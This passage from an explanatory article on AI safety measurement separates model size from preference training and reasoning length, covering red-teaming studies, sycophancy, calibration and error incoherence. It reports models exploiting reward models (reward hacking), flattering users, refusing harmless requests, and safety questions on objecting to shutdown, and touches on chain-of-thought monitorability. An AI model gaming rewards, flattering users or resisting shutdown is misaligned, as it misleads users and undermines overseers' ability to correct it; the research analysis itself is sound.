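A researcher who compared only the small model without preference training and the large model with it would see harmful answers fall from 20% to 6%, and would attribute the whole 14-point drop to size. But without preference training, the larger model did slightly worse than the small one. The Huawei team confounded size and training in the opposite direction by mixing small chat models with large base models from Qwen2.5.

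Even if the team added the trained small model, the study would still need the untrained large one. Without it, the team would have to assume that training helps both sizes equally, which would put the untrained large model at 8% when the true figure is 22%. The untrained models are also worth testing because researchers still dispute whether sycophancy grows with size without RLHF.

With more sizes, or more than two amounts of training, researchers can fit a regression:

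y = a + b log N + c s + d (s log N)

Here *y* is the percentage of harmful answers, *N* is the number of parameters in billions, the logarithm is to base 10, and *s* is the amount of preference training, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. In the example:

- *a* = 20 is the rate for an untrained model with 1 billion parameters.
- *b* = 2 is the change per tenfold increase in size without preference training.
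- *c* = −2 is the effect of full training on a model with 1 billion parameters.
- *d* = −14 is how much the effect of training changes with each tenfold increase in size.

The slope with size among fully trained models is *b* + *d*, or −12. Leaving out the last term would give both rows a slope of −5, the average of their actual slopes of +2 and −12.

The value of *c* depends on the units of *N*. If *N* counts single parameters instead of billions, the same four results give *c* = +124, because *c* is then the predicted effect of training on a model with one parameter. The interaction stays at −14. A reader who sees a coefficient labelled "effect of RLHF" should therefore check which model size it describes.

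Checking whether the equation's straight lines are a good description takes at least a third size and an intermediate amount of training.

### Anthropic's experiments of 2022

Anthropic published two early experiments of this kind, on models that are now long out of date. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tested four types of model at each of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). The plain model saw one example conversation before the user's message, and the prompted model saw 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. For the rejection sampling type, the prompted model wrote 16 responses and a reward model picked out the least harmful. The last type was trained by RLHF with the same kind of reward model.

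Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers to red team the models, that is, to look for weaknesses by trying to make them misbehave. The workers made 38,961 attempts. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had, so skilled attackers could not concentrate on one model size.

After each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. A reward model also scored each of the assistant's replies for harmlessness, and the team kept the lowest score. By that score, the RLHF models became harder to red team as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend, so the effect of size depended on the training. But in the workers' ratings, Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size for any type.

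RLHF had trained the models to earn this kind of score, so the larger ones may have improved partly by getting better at earning it. The workers' ratings avoid that problem but are noisy. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, agreement among all four raters was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that model size and RLHF interact in their effect on the reward model's score, but much weaker evidence that they interact in their effect on harm as judged by people.

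Ganguli and colleagues also matched the size of the reward model to the size of the model being trained, using 2.7 billion parameters for the smaller pair and 52 billion for the larger, so the largest model probably had the best reward model too. The rejection sampling models used the same pairing and showed no trend with size, which suggests that a better reward model alone was not enough to make models harder to attack. But these models were already the hardest to attack at every size, and may have had little room to improve.

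*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) measured how RLHF affects the abilities of models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and text completion, without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average accuracy of small models and raised that of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples, the two largest models did about as well as before RLHF. RLHF also hurt small models' performance on a programming test and improved that of large ones, although none of the feedback was about code.

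Bai and colleagues warned that extrapolating from small models alone could lead to the wrong conclusion. A team that studied only models below a billion parameters would have reported that RLHF reduces ability, which was true of models that size.

Size may not fully explain the reversal. Almost all the preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were learning from judgements about text unlike their own. Bai and colleagues raise this possibility. Before RLHF, they had also trained every size to imitate the 52-billion-parameter model's responses to a prompt about being helpful and harmless, which is a form of distillation, so the difference between a plain model and its RLHF version includes the effect of that step. A cleaner experiment would collect comparisons of responses from every size, or repeat the training with data from a small model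 to see whether the small models then did better.

### Newer experiments

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, kept the reward model fixed while increasing the size of the trained model, and found an interaction in the opposite direction. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF on tests of mathematics, science and coding fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter model to 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter model. The gain also shrank with size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the decline can't be due only to the reward model being smaller than the trained model.

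The conflict with Bai and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Most of the 2022 models were smaller than the smallest one here, so the benefit of RLHF could rise with size up to some point and then fall, which a single coefficient *d* could not describe. Starting scores also affect the comparison. The 9-billion-parameter model began at about 32% on these tests, so a gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. A model that began at 71% would need to gain only 1.9 points to remove the same share. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models limit the gains from RLHF. They measured reasoning, not safety, so their result doesn't show that safety training has less effect on larger models.

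An interaction can also change what a model learns to do, and an average score may not reveal this. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture of mathematical text. The mixture included three collections of solved problems, two with solutions in code and one in ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to school mathematics problems and used no human preferences.

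Both models became more accurate, but they settled on different answer formats. The smaller model soon wrote almost all its answers in one style of code. The larger one moved to ordinary language, although before reinforcement learning that had been its rarest format and had been less accurate than the code. Doubling the amount of one collection in the pretraining data could also change which format became dominant at 150 million parameters. If pretraining text contains several ways of responding to a harmful request, the same safety training might strengthen different ones in models of different sizes. Zhao and colleagues did not test that, but a safety study could look for it by sorting responses into types as well as counting the harmful ones.

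In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) compared the safety of Qwen3 models while varying both model size and preference training method. They trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters using each of two methods. Standard direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the preference pairs in random order, while their own curriculum sorts the pairs from easy to hard and trains in three stages.

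On harmful requests unlike those in training, the curriculum lowered the rate of harmful responses by 1.6 percentage points at the smallest size, 13 at the middle size and 29 at the largest. The larger models were much less safe than the smaller ones with standard DPO, but the rate stayed between 2% and 8% with the curriculum. A team that had tried only standard DPO would have concluded that larger models are less safe.

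The flat trend under the curriculum is less certain than the advantage at 8 billion parameters. Kumar and colleagues trained each model in the size comparison only once. In their main experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model three times with each method, on slightly less data. The harmful response rate averaged 38.1% with standard DPO and 13.3% with the curriculum. The curriculum still did better, but 13.3% is well above the range of 2% to 8%.

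The starting models also differed in who modified them. One person had removed the built-in refusals from the two smaller models, and another had done so for the largest. This difference could account for part of the jump at 8 billion parameters. The comparison also doesn't include the two smaller models before DPO, so we can't tell whether standard DPO was less effective on the larger models or whether they were more harmful to begin with.

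### Why equal steps are not equal doses

Kumar and colleagues used the same data, learning rate and number of passes at every size. Identical settings can still change a small model and a large one by different amounts, so the same value of *s* in the regression may represent different effective amounts of preference training at different sizes.

Their fine-tuning method is one example. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, for some of the model's weight matrices. With their settings, the adapter for a square matrix of width *w* has 32*w* parameters, compared with *w*² in the matrix itself. That is 1.6% at a width of 2,048 and 0.8% at 4,096, so larger models get a relatively smaller add-on.

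Bai and colleagues set the learning rate for RLHF at 1% of the rate used in pretraining. Pretraining learning rates usually fall as models get larger, so their larger models would have taken smaller steps. Their smaller models were harder to keep stable, and the researchers stopped some runs early, so those models got less training than planned.

A more direct measure of dose is how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it began. Researchers usually measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

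KL = average of [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the trained model's probability of response *y* given prompt *x*, and π₀(y | x) is the starting model's. The average is over the trained model's responses, and the logarithm is natural. If those responses are typically 7.4 times as likely under the trained model as under the starting model, the KL is 2.

Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the gain in reward is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between the model being trained and its starting point, so doubling the gain takes about four times the KL. Their explanation is that KL starts at zero and grows with the square of a small change to the model, while reward grows in direct proportion to the change. When they used one 52-billion-parameter reward model to train and score models of every size, the lines plotting reward against the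 square root of KL were roughly parallel, so the same increase in that square root raised reward by about the same amount at each size.

Distance can change the size of an interaction. Suppose that in the invented example the small model ended at a KL of 4 and the large one at 16 after the same number of steps, and that harmful answers fell in proportion to the square root of the KL. At a KL of 4, the large model would be halfway through its 16-point fall, at 14%. The interaction at equal distance is then

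(14 − 18) − (22 − 20) = −6 points

More than half of the original −14 came from the large model moving further in the same number of steps. Both figures are correct, but only the −14 describes what happens when a developer runs the same training program on both models.

The effect of preference training also depends on the reward model. Hou and colleagues trained one 9-billion-parameter model with reward models of two sizes. Its average on five tests rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. If a study increases the reward model's size along with the trained model's, as Ganguli and colleagues did, an improvement from the larger reward model can look like an interaction between preference training and the trained model's size. However, the smaller reward model gave better results on a test of general chat.

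The reward a model reaches is also an unreliable measure of how much preference training it has had, because a model can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model. To detect this, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and used one for RLHF and the other to score the results. In one run the two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Smaller reward models were easier to exploit. Hou and colleagues similarly found that rewards kept rising after scores in mathematics and coding had levelled off.

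### Ways of matching the dose

| What the study holds equal | What the comparison estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data, steps and a stated learning rate rule | what one training program does at each size | the settings may suit some sizes better |
| KL from the starting model | what an equal change in behaviour achieves | equal distances can contain different changes |
| Reward reached | whether size matters among models with equal scores | it removes part of the effect of size |
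| Effort spent tuning each size | what a developer could achieve at each size | the result depends on the budget and the tuning target |

Matching on reward is the hardest to justify. Suppose both models gain 1 point of reward for each unit of √KL, but the small model starts at −1 and the large one at 0. To reach a reward of 2, the small model needs a KL of 9 and the large one a KL of 4, so the small model has had more opportunity to exploit the reward model. The starting reward also depends on size, so equalising the final reward can hide a real effect of size, as adjusting for capability can.

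Matching on KL is better for studying how training works, but the comparison needs a limit on response length. KL adds up over the tokens in a response, so a model that writes longer answers can appear to have moved further from its starting point. Bai and colleagues capped responses at 32 tokens in the experiments with split data and at 128 elsewhere. Many RLHF programs subtract a penalty proportional to the KL from the reward, but using the same penalty coefficient for every model size does not produce equal KL. Bai and colleagues' penalty was weak, reducing the reward by less than 0.1 when the KL was below 100.

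Measuring the fixed-recipe effect requires training every model size on the same data for the same number of steps, preferably repeated at two or three learning rates. Measuring the re-tuned effect requires a separate search for the best training settings at each size, using the same number of trial runs and prompts that are not in the final test. The best amount of training can differ even between models of similar size. Kumar and colleagues shortened the curriculum for one 9-billion-parameter model because the length that suited their two 8-billion-parameter models had begun to lower its answer quality.

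A team can compare model sizes at equal training steps and at equal KL distance using the same runs, so it doesn't have to choose between the two before training. It can use the same reward model for every size, save checkpoints throughout, and record the steps, KL, reward and harmful answers at each one. If larger models benefit more in both comparisons, the finding doesn't depend on which of the two measures of training the team chose. If the sign of the interaction between size and preference training differs between them, the team should report both results and state which measure each one holds equal.

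## When base models and chat models give opposite answers

Few teams can afford to train every model size with and without preference training, so most researchers test existing base or chat models. The choice between the two can determine what they conclude about size. In 2022, Anthropic researchers led by Ethan Perez reported that sycophancy rose steeply with size, even in models with no RLHF. In 2023, an independent researcher ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models and found that base models of every size agreed with the user only about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. Some of OpenAI's fine-tuned models were clearly sycophantic.

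### Three attempts to explain the sycophancy dispute

The test describes a user who holds an opinion, for example about research on language processing, and then asks for the assistant's view, offering two lettered answers. A base model only estimates which letter is likely to come next. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant shares the user's opinion, so a strong preference for agreeing is surprising. The Anthropic researchers suggested that models learn this preference from internet discussions between like-minded people.

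The first possible explanation was a difference in scoring. One of the researchers behind the 2022 study pointed out that it had counted the questions on which the agreeing answer was more likely, whereas the re-analysis averaged the probability of agreeing. For example, a model that gives the agreeing answer a probability of 55% on every question scores 100% by the count but 55% by the average. But when the independent researcher switched to the count, the results hardly changed.

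Another commenter noticed that Anthropic's prompts ended with "I believe the best answer is", which the re-analysis had left out. Adding it raised agreement from 53.7% to 56.7% for davinci, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, and lowered it from 53.5% to 52.6% for the newer davinci-002. These changes are too small and inconsistent to explain a steep trend.

Anthropic's "zero steps" models appear to have been true base models, contrary to the last suggestion. The 2022 sycophancy study describes them as pretrained only, and Perez confirmed that they had not been trained to imitate a helpful assistant. Bai and colleagues had trained their models that way before starting RLHF, and the sycophancy study's models could have learned to agree at that stage if they had received the same training.

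The disagreement therefore remains unexplained. The two companies' models differ in pretraining data and much else. The re-analysis also used only the questions about language research, while the best-known graph from 2022 came from political ones. But the 2022 study found the same basic trend on both sets, so the choice of questions is an unlikely cause. OpenAI's results show that sycophancy doesn't always grow with size in base models, but not that Anthropic's measurements were wrong. Outsiders can't repeat those measurements because Anthropic hasn't released the models.

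A model with "zero steps of RLHF" may still have had other fine-tuning that affects how sycophantic it is. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was sycophantic, although its fine-tuning was supervised and involved no RLHF. Its predecessor, text-davinci-001, had the same number of parameters and the same type of fine-tuning but was much less sycophantic, so the cause is probably the training data.

### Calibration before and after post-training

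Calibration is easier to study because several developers release both the base and chat versions of their models. Studies from 2022 and 2023 had already found that base models were generally well calibrated and that post-training made their calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using two sizes from each of three newer model families. They used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and took the probability a model gave each answer letter as its confidence in that answer.

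To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − confidence|

For example, a model might give 80% of its answers with 90% confidence but get only 70% of those right. If it is perfectly calibrated on the rest, its calibration error is 0.8 × 20, or 16 percentage points.

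| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, chat | Wrong answers, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.6 | 16.7 | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5.7 | 10.9 | 20.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4.3 | 24.2 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 4.0 | 13.7 | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 6.2 | 42.1 | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.3 | 24.5 | 25.5% |

Someone who tested only the base models would conclude that size makes little difference, since the error falls slightly in two families and rises by 4 points in the third. Someone who tested only the chat models would see it fall by 6 to 18 points in every family and conclude that larger models are much better calibrated. (The larger Qwen3 model uses only 3 billion parameters for any one token, so it may not be the larger one by training compute.)

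Most of the improvement in calibration among chat models seems to come from larger models being right more often. A model that was certain of every answer it chose would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, and both Gemma 3 chat models come close to that. In each family, the ratio of calibration error to the share of wrong answers is similar at both sizes, so the larger models were apparently about as confident as the smaller ones.

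This reading assumes the calculation covered only the chosen answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe including all four options, but then a model that was always certain and was wrong 41.9% of the time would score about 21, not 42.

The way researchers ask for confidence also affects the trend. When the chat models had to state a percentage, the error fell with size in Llama, from 51.3 to 41.4, but changed by less than 4 points in the other two families. When the researchers asked base models whether an answer was true and measured the probability of "true", Llama's error fell with size from 19.1 to 2.7. Researchers who make a claim about size and calibration therefore have to name the method as well as the type of model.

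Chat models normally receive questions formatted as a conversation, which could affect their confidence. To check this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also gave the chat models the plain prompts used for the base models. Post-training alone added 13.1 points of calibration error on average, and the conversation format added another 2.7. The models also rated the same answer 16 to 27 points higher, on average, when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user.

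### Why small base models can be well calibrated

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Apple researchers Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. They sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 70% of a model's answers to a question about France's capital mean "Paris", its confidence in "Paris" is 70%.

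Suppose a model's top answer is right only 60% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 70%. Lowering that probability slightly would improve the model's predictions of text, and pretraining tends to find improvements this simple. A small model can benefit as much as a large one, because even a model that gets few answers right can be well calibrated if it spreads its probability over many answers.

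The explanation works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before writing. That is harder when it reasons step by step first, since the answer depends on the reasoning. In tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Chat models were not reliably calibrated in any of these formats. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports a related difference in Llama 2, whose base model was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

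*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training will keep damaging calibration as long as developers don't measure it. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer, while a blind guess on a four-option question scores 0.25 points on average. A developer who trains a model for a high score therefore also trains it to guess.

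Another round of fine-tuning may repair the damage, as *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) proposes. Its experiments use four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, chosen partly for their poor calibration, so the results can't show how common the problem is or whether it is easier to repair in larger models.

### Plausible wrong answers

Some studies put base and chat models on the same graph. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (not answering the question). From the early GPT models to GPT-4, avoidance almost disappeared, and wrong answers replaced much of it.

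The GPT series can't show whether size or post-training caused this. Its first four models are base models that increase from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and all the later ones have had post-training. The title also combines size and post-training, so readers could easily take it to mean that larger models are less reliable regardless of how developers train them.

Zhou and colleagues separated the effects of scale and tuning in a further analysis. Nine of their models, six from BLOOM and three from LLaMA 2, came in a base version and a tuned version with the same pretraining. When the researchers plotted results against training compute, the tuned models avoided far fewer questions than the base models and gave far more wrong answers. Wrong answers also increased with compute among base models. So both compute and tuning seem to matter, although the trend for base models includes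 eight that have no tuned version. The tuning also differed between families, since LLaMA 2's included RLHF and safety training, while BLOOM's consisted of training on many tasks.

The researchers' main measure was the share of incorrect responses among those that were either incorrect or avoidant. Suppose a small model's responses are 10% correct, 60% avoidant and 30% incorrect, and a larger model's are 30% correct, 20% avoidant and 50% incorrect. The measure rises from 30/90, or 33%, to 50/70, or 71%, even though the larger model is correct three times as often.

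The drop in avoidant responses may not be a loss of caution, because in base models these responses were mostly text that nobody could interpret as an answer. A small model that wrote nonsense was counted as avoiding the question, and larger base models may only have learned to write something that looks like an answer. Users still have reason to worry, since a plausible mistake is harder to spot than nonsense, but the result is weak evidence that small base models decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong.

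Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) also criticised the age of the models, the choice of tasks such as anagrams, and the use of non-expert participants. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problem persisted, but they are anecdotal and all come from post-trained models, so they can't separate the effect of post-training from that of size.

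### Forecasting chat models from earlier versions

One simple way to predict a large chat model's behavior from its base model is to assume that post-training has the same effect as it does on a small model. Applied to the calibration results above, this method predicts an error of 46.2 for the larger Gemma 3 chat model, but the actual error is 24.5. The prediction is also too high by 10 points for Qwen3 and by 5 for Llama.

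Even two models of the same size that behave alike can respond differently to the same training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, started with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on about 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics or discussions of harmful requests. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals.

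After fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Identical preference training for helpfulness then lowered the web copy's refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task lowered the rate by 16.9 points for the web copy and 6.1 for the safety copy, although both learned the arithmetic equally well.

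When Lu and colleagues trained a model on both safety text and filtered web text, it kept more of its refusals if the safety text came last. But that model also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' responses were. The safety text seems to have mainly preserved a general tendency to refuse, rather than an ability to recognise harm.

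Lu and colleagues compared the copies after supervised fine-tuning, so their experiment doesn't directly test forecasts from base models. It does show that copies with matching scores at one stage of training can behave differently after the next. A forecaster who tests a base model has to predict the effects of even more training, and the model's scores may not reflect everything that influences those effects.

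The effect may be small in fully trained models. The safety copy's advantage was 9.1 points when the extra text came after 49 billion tokens of training, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The extra 500 million tokens equal about 1% of the earlier training at 49 billion tokens but only 0.0125% at 4 trillion. Keeping the share at 1% after 4 trillion tokens would take 40 billion extra tokens, which the experiment didn't test. Every model had about 1 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether larger models are more or less sensitive. But if a developer ends pretraining with different text for different model sizes, the models could still show a safety trend that size didn't cause, even with identical post-training.

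### Testing matched pairs at every size

Base models show what pretraining makes likely, so they are the right models for testing whether pretraining alone makes larger models more inclined to agree with a user. They can't show how often a finished assistant will flatter someone, which has to be measured in the chat models people use. A trend among chat models can support a claim about the models as released, but attributing the trend to pretraining or to size alone requires more evidence.

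Researchers who want to explain a trend should test the base and chat versions of the same model at every size they include. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' design is a good template, with three tests at each size:

- the base model with a plain prompt
- the chat model with the same plain prompt
- the chat model with its usual conversation format.

Subtracting the first result from the second gives the effect of post-training under that prompt, and subtracting the second from the third gives the effect of the format. Plotting both differences against model size shows whether either grows or shrinks with scale. Intermediate versions, like those released for OLMo 2, can show which stage of post-training produced the effect. Researchers should also count unreadable responses separately from deliberate refusals at every stage, because a small base model's failure to answer could otherwise be mistaken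 for caution.

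## Separating parameter count, reinforcement learning and reasoning length

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, which introduces two variables besides size. The first is the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning, usually on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The second is the number of tokens the model generates for each answer, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. If a company's larger reasoning model behaves more safely than its smaller one, the cause could be its parameter count, its reinforcement learning or the length of its reasoning.

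The formula C ≈ 6ND covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model uses about 2 operations per parameter to generate each token and 6 to train on it, so the total is roughly 8N operations per token if it trains once on everything it generates. A model whose attempts are twice as long uses twice the compute for the same number of attempts. Two models trained for the same number of steps can therefore have had different amounts of reinforcement learning, and outsiders seldom know the number of steps or the amount of reinforcement learning for a commercial model.

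### Length as a setting and as a result

Users of a reasoning model can often set a reasoning budget, as a maximum number of tokens or as a level such as low, medium or high. How much the model writes also depends on its size, its training, the difficulty of the question and chance. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked nine models for different amounts of reasoning. The models wrote more when asked for more, but the correlation was modest, so a study should report the average reasoning length as well as the budget.

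Researchers can test the effect of reasoning length experimentally by setting different reasoning budgets, because they then decide which answers get more reasoning. If they instead compare answers that happened to be long or short, whatever made an answer long may also have made it worse.

Writing the same number of tokens also takes more compute with a larger model. A model with *N* parameters uses about 2 × *N* × *T* operations to write *T* tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model can write 8,000 tokens with the compute that a 32-billion-parameter model needs for 2,000. A researcher who gives both models 2,000 tokens therefore gives the larger one four times the compute.

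### Four designs

| Held fixed | Varied | What the comparison estimates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | reasoning budget | the effect of letting one model reason for longer | the model may not use the extra budget |
| Size and pretraining | checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run | the effect of more reinforcement learning | reasoning length may change as well |
| Reinforcement learning and budget | parameters | the effect of size | equal budgets may produce unequal lengths |
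| Capability | size and reasoning budget | which of two equally able systems is safer | it can't isolate the effect of either factor |

Suppose an early checkpoint reasons for 1,000 tokens on average and gives unsafe answers to 20% of requests, while a late one reasons for 4,000 tokens and gives unsafe answers to 12%. Reinforcement learning has lowered the rate by 8 points in total. If the late checkpoint gives unsafe answers to 17% of requests when limited to 1,000 tokens, 3 of those points remain at equal length and the other 5 depend on the longer reasoning. The split is approximate, because training may not have prepared the late checkpoint to work under that limit.

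Matching on capability usually means letting a smaller model reason for longer until it scores as well as a larger one. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes an experiment that allows this. OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave each one reinforcement learning on the same problems, and tested them at many levels of reasoning effort. It found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability, though it cautioned that much larger training runs might. The quality of the match depends on the capability tests, because two models with equal scores in mathematics and coding may still differ in how well they recognise a harmful request.

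A team that trains its own models can combine all these designs with three reinforcement learning runs, one for each of three model sizes. Saving three checkpoints from each run and testing every checkpoint at three reasoning budgets gives 27 combinations, enough to estimate how the effect of each variable depends on the other two.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning length, budget and size together in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether models fail by doing the same wrong thing every time or by doing different things on different attempts. This matters for safety because a system that consistently pursues an unintended goal calls for different precautions from one that makes erratic mistakes.

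They ran each model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how far individual runs stray from that average. They then defined incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, with both sums taken over all the questions in a test:

incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

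A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors on every run, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent part. The main results measure error with a form of KL divergence, but a version based on the Brier score gave similar patterns and is easier to work out by hand. For a multiple-choice question, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

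Suppose a model chooses the right option on most runs and the same wrong option on a share *p* of them. Each wrong run has an error of 1² + 1² = 2, so the average error is 2p. The average answer gives the wrong option a probability of *p* and the right one 1 − p, so the squared bias is p² + p² = 2p². The variance is the remainder, 2p(1 − p), which is a fraction 1 − p of the average error. The following example applies this to three invented models on a ten-question test.

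| Model | Behaviour | Error rate | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | wrong on half its runs for every question | 50% | 50% |
| Large A | wrong on a tenth of its runs for every question | 10% | 90% |
| Large B | always wrong on one question and right on the rest | 10% | 0% |

The two large models are equally accurate, and both are far more accurate than the small one. Large A is more incoherent than the small model, while Large B is less incoherent. Incoherence can therefore rise with size while bias and variance both fall sharply, so readers need those two values as well as the ratio.

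### Models, tasks and sampling

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all released in 2025 and since superseded. The models answered difficult science questions from GPQA and general knowledge questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They also tried to fix software bugs in SWE-bench, where the error depends on how many of a program's tests still fail. The safety questions came from the 2022 Anthropic study led by Ethan Perez and covered topics such as whether a model objects to being switched off.

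The researchers collected at least 30 runs per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three runs for each set, so the variance reflects sensitivity to the prompt as well as random sampling. A check with 100 runs of o3-mini showed that the averages over all questions settle after about 30 runs, although those for a single question may not.

To study the effect of reasoning length, the researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average and divided them into equal groups. Incoherence rose with length on all four kinds of task. On SWE-bench, where they counted actions instead of tokens, o3-mini started with the lowest incoherence and had the steepest rise. On GPQA, the Qwen3 models of all sizes had almost the same incoherence at a given length, although the larger ones were more accurate.

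### Are longer answers worse, or are the questions harder?

In their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Hägele and colleagues write that failures become more incoherent "as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer". When researchers sort questions by reasoning length, difficulty rises too, because models reason for longer about questions they find difficult. Accuracy fell steadily from the groups with the shortest reasoning to those with the longest. The main result therefore can't show whether longer reasoning or harder questions make errors less consistent.

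To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question. They split each GPQA question's runs at the median length, and split SWE-bench runs the same way by number of actions. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent, though the two groups were about equally accurate. Difficulty can't explain that gap in any simple way, because both groups contain the same questions.

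*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify more. The difference would then be a property of the questions. This could raise incoherence without changing accuracy. By the arithmetic above, a model that is wrong on half its runs has an incoherence of 50% if it always picks the same wrong option, and 67% if it spreads those runs evenly over three wrong options.

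Uncertainty could also cause both the length and the inconsistency. A model that is uncertain between two options on a given run may write more before choosing one. In that case, cutting its reasoning short would not make it more consistent.

Changing the budget tests cause and effect better, and it gave a different result. On GPQA, larger budgets made the models more accurate and slightly reduced incoherence in all except Claude Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the gap in incoherence between naturally short and long runs. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives a model more room to notice and correct its mistakes, but they can't confirm this for the commercial models because the developers don't publish how the budget settings work.

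The length result is therefore useful for prediction. If a model has reasoned for an unusually long time, any error it makes is more likely to be one it would not repeat. But the result gives little reason to think that a larger reasoning budget causes erratic behaviour.

Averaging several answers reduced incoherence much more. With o4-mini, the researchers drew 320 answers to each question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the small invented model above, averaging ten runs would cut the variance from 0.5 to 0.05 and the incoherence from 50% to about 9%. Averaging works for questions with a fixed set of answers, but a system can't average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

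### Incoherence and size

The main size comparison uses MMLU to test Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Bias and variance both fell as the models grew. On the easiest questions, variance fell faster, so larger models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster and incoherence tended to rise, but Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not. Across Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted incoherence better than size did.

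The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also served as a teacher for the smaller ones, so this comparison mixes size with a change in post-training. The way the researchers grouped questions may also distort the results, because they judged difficulty by how long the 32-billion model reasoned. Longer reasoning goes with more incoherence, so the "hardest" group may contain a disproportionate number of questions on which that particular model was inconsistent, and the "easiest" group may contain those on which it was unusually consistent. That would make the largest model appear more incoherent on hard questions and less incoherent on easy ones, which is the pattern they found. Reasoning lengths correlate across the Qwen3 sizes, so the distortion may be small. Grouping the questions by the reasoning length of a model outside the comparison would remove it.

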